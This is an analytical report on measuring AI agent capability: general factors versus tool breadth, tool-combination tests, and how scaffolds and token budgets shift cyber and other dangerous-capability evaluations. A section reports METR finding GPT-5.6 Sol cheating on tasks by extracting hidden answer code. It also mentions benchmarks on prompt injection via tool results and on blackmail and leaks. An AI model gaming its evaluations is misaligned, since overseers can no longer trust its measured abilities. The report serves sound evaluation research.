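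Many psychologists have concluded that a test is invariant across groups of people without checking that its intercepts are equal. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, stress that equal loadings are not enough. In their example, one of three mathematics tests also requires good language skills. A group with weaker language skills will score too low on that test at every level of mathematical ability, even if all the loadings are equal. Only 27 of 110 invariance studies published in 2005 tested the intercepts. Researchers concluded that their tests were invariant in 69 of the 110 studies, but only 16 of those 69 had ruled out a difference in intercepts.

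The closest precedent for comparing agents with and without tools is research on the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) compared earlier and later test-takers on five intelligence tests, including Dutch adults' scores on the Wechsler test from 1967 to 1999. If only the abilities the tests were designed to measure had risen, the loadings and intercepts should have stayed the same. They changed because some subtests had become easier or harder for people of the same estimated ability. Those abilities may have risen, but they can't account for the whole rise in scores.

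Researchers have an advantage with agents because they can test the same model in both settings, whereas the Dutch adults tested in 1967 and 1999 were different people. But the test has several limits.

The most basic limitation is that the equation cannot distinguish a rise in g from a set of tools whose benefits happen to match the pattern of the loadings. Four separate tools that added 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 would produce exactly the same scores as the rise in g. The risk is greatest when the loadings are nearly equal. Zhu's twelve benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79, which corresponds to loadings of about 0.89. On those benchmarks, tools that helped every domain about equally would look like a general gain. The test is much better at detecting a tool that helps in only one or two domains.

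If access to a shell raises each test score in proportion to that test's loading on the general factor, the gain is general in its effects but comes from a tool. An analyst can conclude that performance rose across the battery, but not that the model became more capable.

Tools can also change the loadings, which can be more informative than a change in the intercepts. Suppose a travel tool raises travel booking scores by 0.5 on average. If it also lowers the loading of travel booking from 0.6 to 0.2, an agent one unit below average gains 0.9 and an agent one unit above average gains only 0.1. This tool substitutes for ability, as the toolbox agent's tools do. If the loading instead rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the weaker agent gains 0.2 and the stronger one gains 0.8, so the tool helps capable agents more.

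The number of models limits how much the test can show. In the worst case, everything that g leaves unexplained is luck, which differs between the two settings. With 16 models, the standard error of the gain in web research is then 0.25, so a gain of 0.9 would be easy to detect. But the gains from general ability in software repair and travel booking differ by only 0.15, and detecting that difference would take about 300 models. Repeating each test reduces the effect of luck, so fewer models are needed. A small study can show that a gain is confined to one domain, but it can't confirm that gains are exactly proportional.

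Scores near zero or 100 percent distort the comparison further. Item response theory largely avoids this distortion by measuring gains in log-odds. The effect of a narrow tool then appears as lower difficulty for one domain's tasks relative to all the others.

### Tasks that need two tools

Integrated competence includes the ability to combine tools, and tests with one tool at a time don't measure it. Suppose a task requires an agent to find a supplier's prices on the web and then use a spreadsheet to work out the cheapest order. Researchers test the two steps separately, supplying the correct prices for the second one. The agent succeeds at the first step 80 percent of the time and at the second 70 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, it should complete the whole task

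0.80 × 0.70 = 56 percent

of the time. The rule applies when neither ability can make up for the other. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, use it for simulated agents that search an arena for a reward. They multiply navigation performance by visual performance, because an agent that cannot see the reward gets no benefit from knowing how to move.

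A result well below 56 percent suggests that the agent has trouble combining the steps. It may lose track of the goal, pass the prices on in the wrong format or choose the wrong tool now that it has two. If each step succeeds as often in the chain as it did alone, the whole task must succeed at least 50 percent of the time, because the two failure rates add up to only 50 percent. A rate of 40 percent would therefore show that at least one step had become harder in combination.

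A result above 56 percent is more difficult to interpret, because some tasks may be harder than others at both steps. Imagine that half of the tasks are easy, with success rates of 95 and 90 percent for the two steps, and half are hard, with rates of 65 and 50 percent. The averages are still 80 and 70 percent, and the steps are independent within every task. But the agent now completes

(0.95 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.50) / 2 = 59 percent

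of the tasks. The extra 3 points come from shared difficulty. Pooling the results of strong and weak agents has the same effect, so researchers should calculate the expected rate separately for each agent and, with enough repeats, for each task.

Error recovery can also raise the result. If the agent detects half of its failures at the first step and tries again with the same chance of success, that step's success rate rises to 88 percent and the whole task's to 62 percent. Whether this counts as integrated competence depends on what triggered the second attempt. It counts if the model detects an impossible total in the spreadsheet and goes back to check the prices, but not if a scaffold automatically repeats every failed search. Researchers can separate the two by turning off automatic retries and recording which component started each new attempt.

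The most useful comparison is between agents that are equally good at the separate steps. If the generalist and the toolbox agent both succeed at the first step 80 percent of the time and the second 70 percent, but one completes 57 percent of the chains and the other 30 percent, the quality of the individual tools can't explain the gap. The comparison needs many tasks, because with only 100, an agent with a true completion rate of 56 percent will usually score between 46 and 66 percent.

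The calculation is different when either of two tools can do the whole job. Zhou and colleagues call such abilities compensatory and give the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. Suppose one tool works 80 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. An agent that uses only the first will succeed 80 percent of the time. If failures are independent, an agent that tries the second tool whenever the first fails will succeed 1 − 0.20 × 0.30 = 94 percent of the time. A result of 87 percent would suggest that the agent switches after about half of its failures. Shared difficulty now lowers the expected success rate instead of raising it. With the easy and hard tasks above, even perfect switching would give only 91 percent.

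### Measures for one system at a time

Because the results of factor analysis depend on which systems are in the sample, some researchers have looked for measures that describe a single system. One such measure defines generality by how an agent's success depends on the difficulty of tasks. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the agent solves. Its capability Ψ is the area under this curve. Its spread is

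S = √(2M − Ψ²)

where M is the area under h × ψ(h). Generality is 1/S, so it is highest when the agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it.

Suppose a generalist solves every task up to difficulty 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 and none above it, while a toolbox agent has perfect tools for 60 percent of the domains and fails in the rest. The toolbox agent then solves 60 percent of tasks at every difficulty.

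| | Share solved | Capability Ψ | M | Spread S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 100% up to 6, then 0% | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Toolbox agent | 60% at every difficulty | 6 | 30 | 4.9 |

The generalist and the toolbox agent have equal capability, but the generalist has unlimited generality and the toolbox agent only 0.2. The measure distinguishes them without any data on other agents. It can also detect general individuals in a population with no dominant factor. When 496 people attempted a set of mazes, no factor explained more than about 12 percent of the variance, yet some people solved nearly all the mazes up to a certain difficulty and few harder ones.

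The results depend heavily on how researchers define difficulty. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a bare model and trivial for an agent with a calculator. On a difficulty scale based on bare models, the agent would solve some "hard" tasks while failing easier ones, so adding the calculator would lower its measured generality even though it lost no ability. Researchers could instead estimate difficulty from the results of many agents, but the measure would then depend on which agents they included. They also need to make difficulty comparable across domains, so that a chemistry task at level 6 is as hard as a travel task at level 6.

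Burden and colleagues estimate several abilities for each system. Their method, called a measurement layout, starts from the demands of each task instead of from correlations. An agent that fails to fetch a reward hidden behind a wall may not understand that hidden objects still exist, may have forgotten where the reward was, or may be unable to get round the wall. If it does well on other tasks that need memory and navigation, the first explanation becomes more likely.

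They applied the method to 68 entries in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition for simulated agents, using 69 tasks. For each task, they recorded the reward's size, distance and position relative to the agent. They specified how these features should affect success, and estimated each entry's navigation ability, visual ability, bias to the left or right, and unexplained variation. Some middling entries were noticeably better at navigating than at seeing, or the reverse.

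Burden and colleagues object to factor analysis and item response theory because the results depend on the population and because researchers tend to treat an extracted factor as a real capability. These criticisms are fair, but measurement layouts have a corresponding weakness, because researchers must decide in advance which abilities matter and how they combine. If they leave one out, the method will attribute its effects to the others or to noise. A profile of one system also can't show whether abilities tend to occur together across systems. In the competition, navigation and visual ability were correlated, which Burden and colleagues could see only by comparing the 68 entries.

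Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their method, ADeLe, uses 18 rubrics to rate what each question demands, such as a certain level of knowledge or reasoning. They used it to profile 15 language models on 63 tasks, and then to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. Their predictions were better than those of systems trained to predict success from the question's text alone. The advantage was largest for new tasks and benchmarks.

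A measure of general competence should make this kind of prediction possible. But the ratings describe questions for language models, and a tool changes what a question demands of the model. To do a long multiplication with a calculator, the model has to recognise that the calculator is useful and enter the numbers correctly. To use such scales for agents, researchers would have to rate each task separately for every set of tools, or add scales for the access a task requires and for choosing and combining tools. They could then attribute a failure to a missing database, poor reasoning or a bad choice of tool.

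### Humans and AI on four axes

Item response theory can also give each system several abilities. A 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index does this for AI models and for nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The expected score of test-taker *m* on benchmark *b* is

c_b + (1 − c_b) / (1 + e^−(Σ_k a_bk θ_mk − d_b))

where c_b is the score from guessing, θ_mk is the test-taker's ability on axis *k*, a_bk is how much the benchmark depends on that axis, and d_b is its difficulty. The researchers named the four axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question-answering, which consists mostly of older tests.

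In summer 2026, the leading models scored above every human group on the scientific axis but still below experts on the fluid intelligence axis, which is based mainly on abstract puzzles. On the agentic axis, they roughly matched a skilled generalist. No single scale could show both that people beat the models at puzzles and that the models beat people at science questions. The four-axis model also predicted omitted scores much better than a one-axis version.

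However, the agentic axis is not strong evidence for a separate agentic ability. Only 6 percent of test-taker and benchmark pairs had scores, about six per test-taker. Different runs of the analysis found different axes until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on the agentic axis.

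The formula also adds the abilities together, so strength on one axis can make up for weakness on another. The researchers tried a version in which a task needs all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. The data therefore can't show whether an agent could make up for poor reasoning with good tool use. The model also has no separate term for tools, so the agentic axis may combine skill with access to better tools.

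### Few test-takers and many tasks

Agent studies have few test-takers and many tasks, whereas in human testing many people typically answer relatively few questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined the problems this causes by comparing four estimation methods in simulations with 18,000 conditions, based on six widely used benchmarks. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable model rankings and estimates of task difficulty when there were few models, or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed, for example because they fell into a strong and a weak group.

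*Model or Scaffold?* notes that estimates for individual tasks are poor with 30 agents. If 15 of 30 equally able agents solve a task, the 95 percent interval for its difficulty extends about 0.7 log-odds in each direction, so each agent's chance of solving it could be anywhere from 33 to 67 percent. Adding more tasks doesn't help, because each task still has only 30 results.

Bulut ran a simulation closer to the present question, with 15 models, 6 scaffolds and either 200 or 500 tasks. Using 500 tasks instead of 200 improved the results very little, while testing 60 percent of the possible model-scaffold pairs instead of 30 percent helped more. The predicted success rates for untested pairs were off by about 5 points on average when particular models and scaffolds interacted weakly, and by 14 or 15 points when they interacted strongly.

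The estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. This may contradict Jiang and colleagues less than it seems to, because the true difficulties varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so a correlation of 0.96 still leaves a typical error of about 0.4 log-odds on each task. Bulut's simulation also used the simple Rasch model, which needs less data than models that estimate several numbers for each task. Such estimates may be precise enough to rank tasks but not to support claims about single ones.

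On SWE-bench Verified, ability estimates from 25 randomly chosen tasks correlated at 0.95 with those from all 500. The correlation rose to 0.98 when a program chose each task to match the agent's estimated ability. For a study of tools, it is therefore usually better to spend money on more models and more combinations than on longer tests.

### A study that crosses models, tools and domains

A good study could use the seven domains from the beginning of this report, with a narrow tool for each of the first six and none for the seventh, insurance claims. It should include at least 12 models, some much weaker than the leading ones and several of similar strength, all running in the same scaffold.

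Eight carefully chosen selections from six narrow tools are enough for the main comparisons, whereas testing every combination would take 64. One selection has no narrow tools, and each of the others has three or four. Each tool appears in four selections, and any two tools appear together in two. Having one tool is therefore uncorrelated with having another, which keeps unequal tool budgets from creating a general factor on their own. Each selection should run once with both a shell and a browser and once with neither, for 16 tool sets in all.

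With 20 tasks in each domain and three attempts at each, the main study would need

12 models × 16 tool sets × 7 domains × 20 tasks × 3 attempts = 80,640 runs

The chained tasks would add 25,920 runs. Six tools form 15 pairs, each pair is available in four of the 16 tool sets, and each pair would have four chained tasks, tested whole and as two separate steps. The total of about 107,000 runs is large but realistic, since the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 data that Bulut analysed already contain 62,682 attempts.

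The researchers should write down their predictions and method of analysis before they start. The two extreme hypotheses predict clearly different results:

| Comparison | Integrated competence | Tool breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Add a narrow tool to an agent with a shell and browser | Little gain | Large gain in that tool's domain |
| Compare models in the same tool set | Strong models lead in nearly every domain | Differences between models are small |
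| Predict insurance claims from the other six domains | Accurate prediction | Little or no relation |
| Combine two tools in a chain | Success close to the product of the step rates | Success often well below the product |

The first comparison is fair only if the shell and browser can reach the same data as the narrow tools. Each domain also needs some tasks that a model can solve without any tools. If every agent without a chemistry tool scores zero in chemistry, researchers can't estimate how much chemistry scores depend on general ability.

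With three attempts per task, researchers can separate luck from a real interaction between a model and a tool set. They should also publish the result of every attempt. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for this because results on individual questions can reveal whether a benchmark measures the intended ability or is affected by formatting and leaked answers. In this test, the published results would also let other researchers check whether a tool helped throughout its domain or only on a few tasks.

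Twelve models are enough for a fairly good estimate of a tool's average effect, because each model is compared with itself. If the benefit varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average has a standard error of 2.9 points, however many tasks each model completes. A factor analysis of the same 12 models would be much less reliable, because random scores in seven domains could produce a first eigenvalue of about 3.1 out of 7, by the noise formula used earlier for language models.

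The insurance tasks are the hardest part to get right. Researchers could write them around the rules of a fictional insurer so that no model has seen the answers, but a developer may still have trained its model on similar work. The small number of models also limits the precision of the result. If scores in the first six domains correlate at 0.8 with scores on insurance claims, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.42 to 0.94. Researchers could then conclude that the scores are related, but they would need more models to distinguish a moderate general core from a strong one.

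## How far do tools and scaffolds change dangerous-capability results?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could help cause severe harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. In cyber tests, a larger budget or a better scaffold can raise the same model's score enough to change a judgement about risk, although most of the recent progress probably comes from better models.

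Evaluators want to know the most a model could do for a skilled and determined user. They try to bring out that ability with prompts, tools, scaffolds and sometimes extra training, a process called elicitation. Scaffolds matter more here than their small share of the variance suggests, because an attacker can try several and keep the best. On Terminal-Bench, a given model's ability varied between scaffolds with a standard deviation of 0.57 in log-odds. The best of nine scaffolds would on average be about 0.85 above the mean, enough to raise a 5 percent chance of success on a task to 11 percent.

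### Which tests use a bare model?

Most cyber tests use agents, because a model can't examine a computer without tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models in two ways. Its narrow tasks test skills such as reverse engineering, or working out how a program operates without its source code. Its cyber ranges are whole simulated networks where an agent has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in order and recover from failures.

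In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), British, European and Australian evaluators ran two openly available models on two public benchmarks, Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level security puzzles, and Intercode, which has 79 tasks. They varied the test settings to measure how much these affect success.

A bare model can take biology knowledge tests, because the answers are only text. Tests that involve analysing data or designing molecules usually require an agent with databases and scientific software. A bare model's low score on a knowledge test is weak evidence of safety, since a search tool may supply the missing facts, and a high score doesn't show that an agent could complete a long project.

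Tests of AI research ability use agents that write and run code. Evaluators often report a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes at a given success rate.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI deliberately left a way in for models to find in its earlier ranges, but left none in this one. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of those OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

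| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that the models started on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many security-testing programs. They had no login details for the company's network. Their instructions gave only the goal of taking administrative control of the research part of the network. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability includes a similar ability, carrying out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

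The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. The test was harder in other ways, because the models had no internet access and the small network had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways to break in.

The jump can be attributed to the models only if all three had the same scaffold, budget and starting access. Even if the scaffolds differed, an ordinary difference between them would probably be too small to explain the jump. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 percent. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate was 10 percent, the gap between the two rates would be at least 3.2 log-odds. On Terminal-Bench, the typical difference between two scaffolds running the same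 model was about 0.8 log-odds, a quarter of that gap.

However, completion rates on a long attack exaggerate differences in ability, because modest improvements at each step compound. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. An agent that succeeds at each step 93 percent of the time, independently, completes all 32 in only 10 percent of runs. At 99 percent per step, it completes them in 72 percent of runs. The gap on each step is about 2.0 log-odds, which is still two and a half times the typical difference between scaffolds.

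The improvement was smaller when the security company Irregular gave the models 226 separate challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent), according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy also doesn't prove that it lacked the ability. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the same model's score on the visual puzzle games rose after two changes to the harness. One kept the model's earlier reasoning in its history, and the other condensed the history when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness,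 but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with the new settings. Puzzle games are very different from company networks, but both require an agent to remember over many steps what it has already tried.

The way the Astra models succeeded is evidence of integrated competence. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built or repaired tools when existing ones were not enough, much as the office agents in an earlier section wrote substitutes for missing tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its previous ranges. But Kali Linux already supplies a wide range of tools, so the result doesn't show how well the models would have done without them.

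### Larger budgets for the same model

Much of the clearest evidence about elicitation concerns token budgets. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the scaffold stops a run when the model reaches its token limit. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrow tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* keeps the low limit because a fixed budget and a simple scaffold make models from different years comparable, and because without the limit the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI acknowledges that the scores understate what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and removing it let the model solve the sixth on every attempt too.

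Testing every model with the same modest setup is the best way to compare models over time, but it can be a poor test of danger because it won't show the most an attacker could get from one of them.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint study with Irregular on the effect of larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million, which works out to about 5.4 points per doubling.

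Such budgets are inexpensive. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60. But 50 million tokens would still have been too few for at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. Tests with a small token budget therefore underestimate the newest models most and understate the gap between strong and weak models. AISI could not precisely separate the contributions of the scaffold and the model, but it compared models in the same type of scaffold and concluded that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model. The scaffold was still necessary, because its compaction tool let the models keep track of a history too long for them to read at once.

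According to The Decoder, AISI found that extra budget helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running a program. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. Extra budget might also not help on a biology test that consists of questions, but it might help if software can check a design immediately, as in a cyber test. Laboratory results take much longer, so an agent can't use them to correct itself within a short run.

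The Decoder also reports a relation between human working time and token use across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. This relation can't be a fixed law, because Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more within 2.5 million tokens on every attempt. Better models may need fewer tokens for the same task, even as they make better use of a large token budget.

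### Different scaffolds for the same model

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed early evidence that a finished model can become much more capable through tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing the best of several answers, and training on specially generated data. To compare these techniques, they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. For example, if giving a model a browser raises its score as much as training it with five times the compute would, the gain is 5.

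Most of the reviewed techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Additional training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The estimates are rough because they came from published results rather than new experiments, and each applied only to the tasks in those results. They also came from models that are now old, so they don't show how much a modern model would gain.

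*Cochise* (2026), which presents a scaffold for automated security testing, argues that a scaffold that organises long tasks will bring only a temporary advantage if models learn to do this themselves. It cites earlier findings that an explicit structure helps smaller models with attacks on several machines, while the strongest models can do well with a minimal scaffold. On ordinary coding, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that differences between three models explained nine times as much variance as differences between three scaffolds.

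A detailed plan built into a scaffold substitutes for planning ability, so it helps weak models most. A large token budget gives a model more opportunities to use the ability it already has, but a weak model may use the extra tokens to repeat its mistakes. This is consistent with AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large budgets. As models improve, elaborate scaffolds could therefore become less important and large budgets more important.

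Scaffolds may also differ in which tasks they solve, even when their average scores are similar. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) ran one model, alias2-mini, in several scaffolds on the same security challenges, with the same budget for each. It concludes that combining different scaffolds works better than using any single one.

Part of the advantage of combining scaffolds comes from having more attempts. Suppose each of two scaffolds has a 40 percent chance of solving any task on each independent attempt. Running both solves 64 percent of the tasks, but so does running one of them twice. The combination beats repeated runs of one scaffold only if the two are good at different tasks. If each always solves its own 40 percent of the tasks and the two sets don't overlap, the combination solves 80 percent, while repeating one scaffold still solves 40 percent. A danger test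 should therefore compare a combination of scaffolds with the same number of runs of the best single scaffold.

### Which part designed the proteins?

A harmless example from biology shows how hard it can be to tell how much each part of a composite system contributes to the result. Suppose a general-purpose language model reasons and writes code to design new proteins that bind to chosen target molecules. Such proteins are useful in developing medicines.

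Specialised biology models help to supply protein sequences, which are the orders of a protein's building blocks, and to choose which candidates to test. If 12 percent of the designs then bind in the laboratory, that figure reflects the performance of the combined system rather than that of the general model alone.

Comparing the general model with and without the specialised models would show how much the specialised models add. A third condition, with a simple program running the specialised models in place of the general model, would show how much the general model adds. If that setup reached 10 percent on the same targets, the general model would have contributed very little to the success rate, whereas if it reached only 2 percent, the general model would have contributed most of it. Even in the first case, the general model might have made the work possible for someone without the training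 to run the specialised models, which would need a test with human users.

Similarly, a dangerous-capability test in biology that covers only the general model will miss what it can do with specialised software. But if evaluators test only the two together, they can't tell whether a stronger general model would make the system more capable.

### Measuring AI research when agents cheat

The best-known time horizons come from the non-profit METR, which measures them on software tasks, which make up a large part of AI research. Its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how the scaffold can affect what counts as success. METR (2026) ran the model in a basic ReAct harness and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated in that harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR believes the prompts in a scaffold can affect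 how often models cheat.

An agent might solve 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheat on 20 and fail the other 30. Its success rate is then 50 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 62.5 percent if those 20 tasks are excluded. Time horizons are usually reported at a 50 percent success rate, so this choice can change them considerably. METR found that its measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

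A different prompt could lower the cheating rate and raise or lower the score without changing the model's research ability. Cheating is also useful evidence in a danger test, because an agent that finds and exploits a fault in its test environment has shown some security skill, even if it has not done the research task.

### Do danger scores follow the general factor?

If danger scores followed the general factor closely, ordinary benchmarks could give early warning of dangerous abilities. Cyber and software abilities have improved at similar rates, which fits this idea. In February 2026, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software from METR's data. Digital Watch reports in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of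 AISI's ranges, after Claude Mythos Preview, and that AISI saw this as a sign that cyber progress was not limited to one model family.

But similar growth rates are weak evidence of a shared ability, for the same reason that release date complicated the factor studies of ordinary benchmarks. To test for a shared ability properly, researchers would need general and dangerous-capability scores for many models of about the same age, all tested with the same tools and budget.

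Even with a strong correlation, some models could do better on a dangerous-capability test than their general scores suggest. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If a cyber test correlated with a general index at that level, and the scores followed a bell curve, a model with an average general score would still have about a 9 percent chance of being more than one standard deviation above average in cyber. With no correlation, the chance would be 16 percent. A general index could help evaluators decide which models to test first, but they would still need to run cyber tests on models with unremarkable general scores.

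A model can also fail a test because it lacks an ability other than the one the test focuses on. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview failed AISI's Cooling Tower range, which focuses on attacking industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

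### Safe behaviour is a different measurement

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks and found no reliable common factor. The benchmarks ranked the models very differently. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in tool results, and AgentHarm tests whether it will carry out harmful tasks. The study concerns how agents behave rather than what dangerous things they can do.

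The researchers analysed the three safety scores together with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. With rank correlations, parallel analysis retained no factors. The first component explained 40.8 percent of the variance across the five tests (an eigenvalue of 2.04), just below the noise threshold of 2.18. With ordinary correlations, it explained 48.7 percent (an eigenvalue of 2.44), which is above that threshold. The result therefore depends on the type of correlation used, and 18 models are too few to rule out a common factor. The researchers make no claim about whether one exists.

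General knowledge, measured by a combined score on MMLU and GPQA, correlated at 0.60 with success on the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench. It correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. But this second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the sample to 40 models, and they could not establish whether the change was real.

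AgentHarm's score also mixes willingness with ability. It measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best score of the 18, at 0.89 out of 1, but the score alone doesn't separate refusals from failed attempts. A better scaffold could make such a model look less safe without making it more willing to cause harm. Evaluators can distinguish willingness from ability by recording refusals and failed attempts separately, and by testing ability with the safeguards off, as AISI did on Zero Energy.

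## Should danger thresholds apply to the model or to the whole agent?

A danger threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has to add safeguards, restrict access or stop development. The threshold should apply to the model, but evaluators should judge the model by the most dangerous agent that someone could plausibly build on it. Evaluators can miss capabilities that tools add if they test only the bare model or one finished product, since other people will build different agents on the same model. European rules and OpenAI's safety framework already partly follow this approach, setting most thresholds for models but calling for tests with tools and scaffolds.

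### What each hypothesis implies

If agents' performance depends mostly on a general capability factor, a model's score without special tools predicts what most agents built on it can do. It would then make sense to apply danger thresholds to the model. Evaluators could test each model once and apply the result to thousands of products, because adding a narrow tool would rarely change their judgement.

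Two shortcuts depend partly on this assumption. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, lets them skip independent external tests of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the old one on short benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if the company fine-tunes or compresses a model that is below the High threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect that it is significantly more capable.

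If an agent's abilities depend mostly on the range of tools it has, a new tool can add a dangerous skill without any change in the model. A model that scores poorly in biology might become dangerous once someone connects it to design software and laboratory equipment, and evaluators could not have predicted this from its old score. They would have to test combinations of models and tools, and controlling who can use the laboratory equipment might prevent more harm than restricting the model.

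The experiments with tools favoured a general core whose usefulness depends on access to tools. In that case, evaluators can't judge the danger from the model or the tool alone. Suppose the threshold is a 50 percent success rate on a set of dangerous tasks. A weak model has log-odds of success of −3, a strong one has −1, and a specialised tool adds 1.5 to both.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
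|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 5% | 18% |
| Strong model | 27% | 62% |

Only the strong model with the tool exceeds the danger threshold, so testing the strong model alone would give false reassurance. Banning the tool would needlessly restrict people who use it with the weak model, and banning the strong model would needlessly restrict everyone who uses it without the tool.

In the office experiments, strong models with a shell wrote their own substitutes for narrow tools, so withholding a narrow program from such a model may achieve little. Withholding a password, a network connection or a machine that makes DNA is more effective because the model can't write a substitute.

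### The cost of each mistake

False reassurance leaves a dangerous agent without enough safeguards. Needless restriction slows useful work, including the work of people who defend networks or develop medicines. Let C_m be the cost of missing a dangerous agent, C_n the cost of restricting a harmless one, and p the probability that the agent is dangerous. Restriction has the lower expected cost when

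p > C_n / (C_n + C_m)

If failing to restrict a dangerous agent is 50 times as harmful as restricting a safe one, a developer should restrict any agent with more than a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. To leave an agent unrestricted, the developer needs good evidence that it is safe, because a lack of evidence of danger would rarely bring the probability that low.

OpenAI followed similar reasoning in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company was tightening security around GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, because it could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical threshold. In September, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached it.

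OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training, prompted by both Astra and an earlier security incident. Monitoring OpenAI's models used extra computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the computation being monitored. A developer that took such precautions for every agent would lose a great deal of time and computing power to false alarms.

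### A small scaffold share can hide a large risk

Models account for 88 percent of the variance in agents' ability on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but this doesn't mean safety testers can ignore scaffolds. In the data from *Model or Scaffold?*, the same model's ability varies between scaffolds with a standard deviation of 0.57 log-odds.

If scaffold effects follow a bell curve, a scaffold at the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above average, or 0.93 log-odds. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 30 percent of the time in an average scaffold. Its log-odds are ln(0.30 / 0.70) = −0.85, and the better scaffold raises them to

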